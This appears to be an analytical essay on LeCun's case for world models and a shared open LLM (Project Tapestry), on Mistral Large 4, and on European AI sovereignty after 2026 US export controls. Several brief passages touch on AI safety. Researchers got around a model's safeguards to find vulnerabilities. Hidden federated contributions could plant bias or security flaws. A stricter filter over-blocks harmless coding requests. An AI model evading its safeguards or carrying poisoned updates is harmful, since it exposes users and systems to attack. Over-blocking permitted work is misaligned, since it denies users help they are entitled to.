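LeCun told Handelsblatt that LLMs would "not lead to intelligence on a human level". But at VivaTech in June 2026 he said he uses them and finds them effective for translation and code, according to Iakovou in *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*. He also exempts coding and mathematics from his criticism, for example in his UN speech.

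LeCun's estimate in June that LLMs could invent "a little bit" in the fields he exempted was too low. In November 2026, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

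The proofs don't bring a domestic robot any closer, and they don't refute his larger claim, since he expected LLMs to do well in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) offers some support for his distinction. It gave two models a more open-ended research problem, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

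Calling LLMs a "dead end" is risky advice for Europe, though. Programming and mathematics are large parts of engineering and AI research. A laboratory with an excellent LLM can use it to write and test the software for a world model, so a country that falls behind in LLMs may also be at a disadvantage in building world models.

### Has Silicon Valley left the field open?

At RAISE, LeCun said that Silicon Valley was stuck in a trench "that everybody is digging", because each company feared falling behind if it left LLMs. He therefore saw world models as an opening for Europe, which he said "has not lost that race."

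American companies are already developing world models. Shimel (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta, Runway, World Labs and Waymo among the developers, along with the British company Wayve. In September 2026 World Labs, co-founded by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, released Atlas, a model that generates up to a minute of video and reconstructs real places in three dimensions from a few photographs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as a generative model, the kind that LeCun said "does not work in the real world". Atlas shows that Californian researchers are working on the physical world, but it doesn't settle whether generative models work there, because reconstructing a room is easier than planning what a robot should do in it. Later that month World Labs agreed to join the American chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026).

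LeCun's claim is more plausible if it is about JEPA, which fewer companies have adopted. Europe would then have a head start only if JEPA outperforms the generative approach, and American companies could still copy whatever AMI Labs publishes.

### Why LeCun wants a shared LLM

The second proposal concerns the LLMs that LeCun hopes to surpass. He regards them as stores of human knowledge and thinks countries need some control over them whether or not world models succeed.

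LeCun bases his argument on his expectation that AI assistants will become people's main source of information. In his June 2026 speech to the UN, which Belshaw transcribed, he predicted that assistants in smart glasses would eventually see and hear whatever their owners do. He wants people to have many assistants to choose from, "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press".

The comparison with the press is a good one, but newspapers differ because they have different owners, reporters and editors. Assistants built on one shared model would be more like newspapers that all rewrite stories from the same news agency. Whether they would really differ depends on how far each country can change the model after receiving it.

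### Training a model without sharing the data

Project Tapestry is the attempt to build that shared model. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it on 8 April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. It relies on federated training, which in its basic form goes as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every participant the same model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own documents.
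3. Each sends back the changed parameters and keeps the documents.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, giving more weight to participants with more data.
5. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose one library has 100 documents and another has 300. After local training, one parameter has the value 2 at the first library and 4 at the second. The coordinator sets the new value to (100 × 2 + 300 × 4) ÷ 400 = 3.5, and does the same for every other parameter in the model.

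If the consortium weights by quantity, the result lies closer to the larger library's value. This is sensible if the documents are alike, but awkward for a project meant to protect small cultures, because Estonian has much less influence than English. If every country gets equal weight instead, a small or badly prepared collection can distort the whole model.

Sending the parameters is also slow. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 GB, and every participant has to upload that much at each exchange. This takes about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second. Chips in a single computing centre normally combine their results after every training step. If participants did the same for 100,000 steps, each would spend five years uploading over that connection. Exchanging after every 500 steps would cut this to less than four days, but the copies would drift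 further apart between exchanges, and averaging them can produce a bad model even when each copy is good.

### What Tapestry has built

About 30 researchers and partners met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes a shared base model surrounded by "sovereign" versions that participants own and adapt. Participants can keep their data in-house and send back only parameter changes, which maintainers review before merging and can later undo. They can also contribute less sensitive data directly. People from Inria, the Paris AI institute PRAIRIE and the French company Pleias took part, but the list of attendees includes nobody from Mistral.

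The first results came on 1 September. Four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only parameters, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026). The participants included BharatGen, India's state-backed AI consortium, and Monash University in Australia. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training unchanged made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power and network capacity than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of updates from it. Training continued when a site lost its connection.

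These results cast doubt on the AI Alliance's claim at launch that "the science is ready" and only coordination remained. Two sites with unequal equipment already had trouble learning from each other, and LeCun wants dozens of countries to take part.

Another finding bears directly on LeCun's argument about diversity. Further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. An assistant could therefore give typically French answers to a questionnaire about values and still behave much like the original model. The AI Alliance published this finding and made it a question for the next stage.

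Tapestry has not yet released its own base model. As of late November 2026, its roadmap included a small one by the end of the year and a frontier-scale attempt no earlier than summer 2027, if there is enough money, data and computing power. The named partners also include Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University, but no French institution. The project has not published its total computing power. Analytics India Magazine reported that BharatGen has secured 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips, but these are for its own models.

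The workshop report argues that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people will choose the better foreign model. By that standard, Tapestry is far from its goal. But the standard may be too strict, because a ministry that wants to summarise confidential files can use a model well behind the frontier, as long as it can run the model on its own machines.

### Privacy and control

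Documents can leak some of their contents even if they stay with the participant, because models can memorise passages and someone who compares the parameters before and after local training may be able to work out part of what the participant used. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the combined update. With differential privacy, participants add random noise so that no single document has a noticeable effect, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. Tapestry has assigned both methods to a provisional working group, according to its technical website.

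Secure aggregation also conflicts with the plan to review and undo individual contributions, because it hides those contributions from the reviewers. A participant who wanted to plant a political bias or a security flaw would benefit from the secrecy. The consortium will have to decide how much each member must reveal, and who may reject a government's contribution.

### The comparison with Linux

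LeCun expects open models to win, as did Linux, the free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. He told the UN that in the late 1990s, anyone starting an internet service bought proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems, but that a few years later most had moved to cheap hardware and open-source software. He calls the same outcome for AI "inevitable".

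The commercial part of the comparison with Linux is plausible. Companies paid programmers to work on Linux because they sold machines or services that ran on it. Chipmakers have a similar interest in open models, which give more customers a reason to buy chips. LeCun lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the groups involved in Tapestry, and World Labs said it and AMD were committed to "widely accessible open models".

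Producing the model jointly differs from developing Linux. A programmer could improve Linux on an ordinary computer in a weekend, and other programmers could read the change before accepting it. Nobody can read a change to 100 billion parameters, so reviewers have to test how the new model behaves, and they may miss problems they do not test for.

Training also needs a lot of equipment at once. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, repeating that run on BharatGen's entire allocation would take about 80 days, assuming nothing went wrong and India used the chips for nothing else. A consortium could afford this once, but it would have to keep paying for large training runs to stay near the frontier, whereas Linux developers can keep most of their old code when they release a new version.

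## Dependence on US models, Mistral and the dispute over European frontier AI, June–December 2026

In June 2026, users across Europe lost access to two of the world's most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of US export controls. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners got Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The US Department of Commerce imposed the controls on 12 June, citing national security.

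The order required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, though some American organisations got Mythos back slightly earlier. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

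The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order harmed Europeans much more than it hindered attackers.

When Fable came back, Anthropic had also added a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless coding requests than before and passes blocked requests to an older model. Someone running a downloaded model can decide whether to accept such a change.

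The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so customers could fall back on older ones. Most could probably cope for the 19 days it lasted, but nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last. In the Assemblée nationale, the deputy Paul Midy asked what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Donald Trump. The technology analyst Benedict Evans called the order "a massive boost to open source models" (Evans (2026)).

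At VivaTech in Paris a few days later, LeCun said he had talked to several governments that wanted sovereignty in AI, "and I believe they are right," Maddyness reported. He thought the American ban used AI as a tool of power, but expected it to have little effect in the end, according to TechCentral.ie. He also attacked Anthropic's own decision to limit Mythos to selected companies, attributing it to "arrogance and a superiority complex".

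Publishing the weights of Mythos would have prevented both restrictions, but it would also have given everyone a model that, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The case therefore supports LeCun's argument about dependence but not his argument that open models are safe.

### "No credible provider"

At the RAISE Summit in July, LeCun said he saw "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore. They're all Chinese," French Tech Journal reported. In January, the CFA Institute (2026) had already quoted him as saying that Meta "used to be a leader in providing open-source systems" but had lost ground over the past year. *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, The Next Web's account of the July talk, also attributes the lack of a credible Western provider to Meta's retreat from Llama.

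LeCun does not make an exception for Mistral in either account, though neither is a full transcript. He seems to have said very little about the company in 2026. He did not name it in his UN speech in June, where he said that the LLMs some countries build are "good, they're not great". France is an obvious candidate for one of those countries, but he was speaking generally.

Another remark in that speech may help explain what he meant by "credible". According to Belshaw's transcript, he said, "In the end, people will just use the best system that's around." By that standard, an open model won't keep its users if better systems are available, and in July no Western company had an open model near the top.

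By a more ordinary standard, LeCun was wrong. Mistral's flagship model at the time carried the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), so any company could download it, change it and offer it to customers. LeCun also had a reason to stress the gap, because he was on stage promoting Project Tapestry, which is easier to justify if the West doesn't already have an open platform.

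Mistral's own behaviour that summer gives LeCun's argument some support. Since August it has hosted GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its platform, which suggests customers wanted something Mistral's own models did not provide. Because Mistral has the weights, nobody in China can switch the model off.

### Mistral's autumn

In September Mistral raised 3 billion euros, the largest round ever by a European technology company, at a valuation above 21 billion (Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine*). One of its founders told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that the company was spending 1 billion euros a year on research and development. The new money would cover three years of that spending, but Mistral wants six times its current computing capacity within a year and plans to seek more investment.

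Mistral launched a preview of its new flagship, Large 4, on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European computing centres, on data in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language.

Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding. These are some of the results it published:

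| Test | Task | Mistral Large 4 | Best Chinese open model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code that a project would accept | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a command-line terminal | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Find, reproduce and repair security flaws | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

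The leads in coding are tiny. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral has also promoted Large 4 as the best open model for cyber defence, although two Chinese open models are ahead of it in Mistral's own chart. Large 4 got the highest score of any model on one cyber test, 82%, but Maier points out that several leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

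On the broader Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, Large 4 came tenth of 23 models. In its description of the model, Mistral concedes that the leading Chinese open models are better overall and claims first place only among Western ones. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview had already trailed open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, although it was the best model from outside the United States and China.

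Mistral publishes the weights of a capable model, so "they're all Chinese" is not a fair description of open models. LeCun is still right that the best ones come from China.

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in October that the company would catch up with the American giants within months (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026)). Large 4 is improving quickly; three more weeks of training raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%. But in blind coding comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, to Large 4 in 78% of comparisons.

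### What a customer can do with Large 4

Anyone can download Large 4, modify it and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. The previous flagship had no such condition. A hospital can therefore run Large 4 on its own machines, but a regional cloud company would need the licence to run it for twenty hospitals. Because of this condition, Mistral may also lose the AI Act's exemption for open models, which requires a free licence.

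Few hospitals will run the model themselves, because its weights take up about 1,050 GB at one byte per parameter and it needs a server with several expensive chips. The cost of running it was the preview's biggest weakness, according to LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026). Mistral has since reported that the finished model produces 30% less text to complete the Terminal-Bench tasks, which makes it cheaper to run.

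Mistral's own service is cheaper, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a ministry could turn a million documents of 5,000 tokens each into 500-token summaries for about $4,550. It would then depend on Mistral's servers, but it could move to its own servers if Mistral raised the price or changed the service, an option Fable's customers did not have in June.

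### Mensch: build frontier models in Europe

Mensch wrote in a 15 October essay, *Build or surrender*, that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake", according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that Europe had made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than 260 billion euros a year. The owner of a closed model sets its price, decides what customers may do with it and chooses which versions stay available.

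Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, says software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. If the models are American, he argues, money that used to pay European engineers goes to the United States.

A downloaded Chinese model avoids many of these problems, because its developer cannot raise the price of a copy or take it away. But the developer can stop publishing new versions, or publish them under a worse licence. Llama's users faced this when Meta stepped back. Europe can protect itself against that only if somebody in Europe knows how to train the next model, which is the best argument for Mistral. That protection is incomplete, since Mistral tightened its own licence between one flagship model and the next.

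The difficulty is the price, since Mistral's 3 billion euros was a European record and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in a single year. Mensch may be right, but he sells the product he is telling Europe to buy, which is a reason to check his forecasts against the benchmarks.

### Von der Leyen and Junestrand: use the models that exist

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Max Junestrand, who runs the legal AI company Legora, think Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. Von der Leyen argued this in her State of the Union address.

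A lawyer who can check a contract in an hour instead of a day benefits no matter who trained the model. The approach doesn't require Europe to outspend anyone. It also addresses a real weakness, since France's national auditors found in 2025 that the state had done too little to help ordinary companies use AI.

The June suspension is the obvious objection. Companies can protect themselves by designing software that works with several models and keeping an open model in reserve, but then they rely on Mistral or a Chinese company to continue training good ones.

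Peter DeSantis, an Amazon executive, proposed a compromise at VivaTech in which countries would keep sensitive data at home and control how AI is governed, but use large shared cloud centres. Fortune (2026) noted that Amazon is the world's largest cloud provider. His proposal would help with privacy, but it would not have kept Fable running, because the model also disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, wherever customers stored their data.

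### LeCun: share the LLM and compete on something else

LeCun told the UN that many countries had perhaps lost, or were losing, the race to build LLMs. Mensch thinks Mistral can still catch up. LeCun would rather countries train one open LLM together, through Tapestry, and compete on world models, where he thinks nobody has won yet.

A shared model would spread the cost, and no single government could withdraw it. If world models turn out as LeCun expects, Europe would also avoid spending billions to come third with a technology that is about to be overtaken. But he is asking Europe to wait, since neither Tapestry nor AMI Labs has a finished model yet. By contrast, a company that lost access to Fable on 12 June could have switched to a Mistral model the same day.

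All of these plans still depend on American chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia was among the company's backers in 2025, French Tech Journal reported. Tapestry's participants and the data centres that serve companies like Legora will need similar hardware. DeSantis said no country, including the United States, has truly sovereign infrastructure.

Still, losing access to new chips would hurt Europe more slowly than losing access to a model, though not necessarily less. Anthropic had to shut off Fable immediately. If Washington stopped chip exports to France, Mistral could keep running Large 4 on the processors it already has. Its sixfold expansion would be in trouble, but Europe would have months or years to respond.

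### The November letter

On 18 November, LeCun and 58 other entrepreneurs and scientists from all 27 EU countries published an open letter to Europe's leaders. The signatories included Philippe Aghion, who had co-chaired the French AI commission, and the heads of DeepL and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. EU governments and the European Parliament were negotiating the 2028–2034 budget at the time, and the signatories warned that anything left out of it would not exist before 2035.

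According to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026), they wanted:

- a dedicated AI budget, within the proposed European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme, that would attract several times as much private money;
- a preference for European AI providers in current EU spending on IT, and governments willing to act as major early customers;
- independent research institutes led by scientists, with money from the EU and its member states;
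- less red tape, and one set of rules under which a company could operate across the EU;
- more pension and insurance savings for growing companies;
- yearly reviews by EU leaders, with published targets for investment, computing power, talent and adoption.

They named no sum, although they complained of "featherweight budgets".

The institutes are consistent with what LeCun has said for years about research, as is the request for capital, which he made at Davos in January 2025. The preference for European providers is harder to reconcile with his views. He supports openness because he thinks users should be able to inspect, adapt and keep a model, and he praised Chinese developers at VivaTech for allowing this. But a European company can sell a closed model. If the EU buys one, its supplier is subject to European law, but the EU cannot keep the model if the supplier goes bankrupt or is bought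 by an American company.

The letter's signatories did not ask governments to pick a national champion, but in LLMs the effect may be similar, because Mistral is the European company best placed to win such contracts. AMI Labs could also benefit once it has something to sell. LeCun may have signed more for the budget and the institutes than for the purchasing proposals. A rule requiring suppliers to hand over model weights would suit his argument better than one based on where they are headquartered.

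In a June speech at the end of VivaTech week, Macron had also called for support for open source and urged Europeans to "prefer European tech", according to Lellouche (2026) in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*. He did not want them to become consumers of technology that others make.

A government can follow both parts of that advice by running Large 4 on its own machines. It has to choose between them when the best open model is Chinese, as it was throughout the autumn, or when the European product is closed. LeCun's arguments favour the open model in both cases, while Macron also has to consider Mistral's interests. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French government champions the company, but that critics elsewhere in the EU doubt one national champion is enough for the continent.
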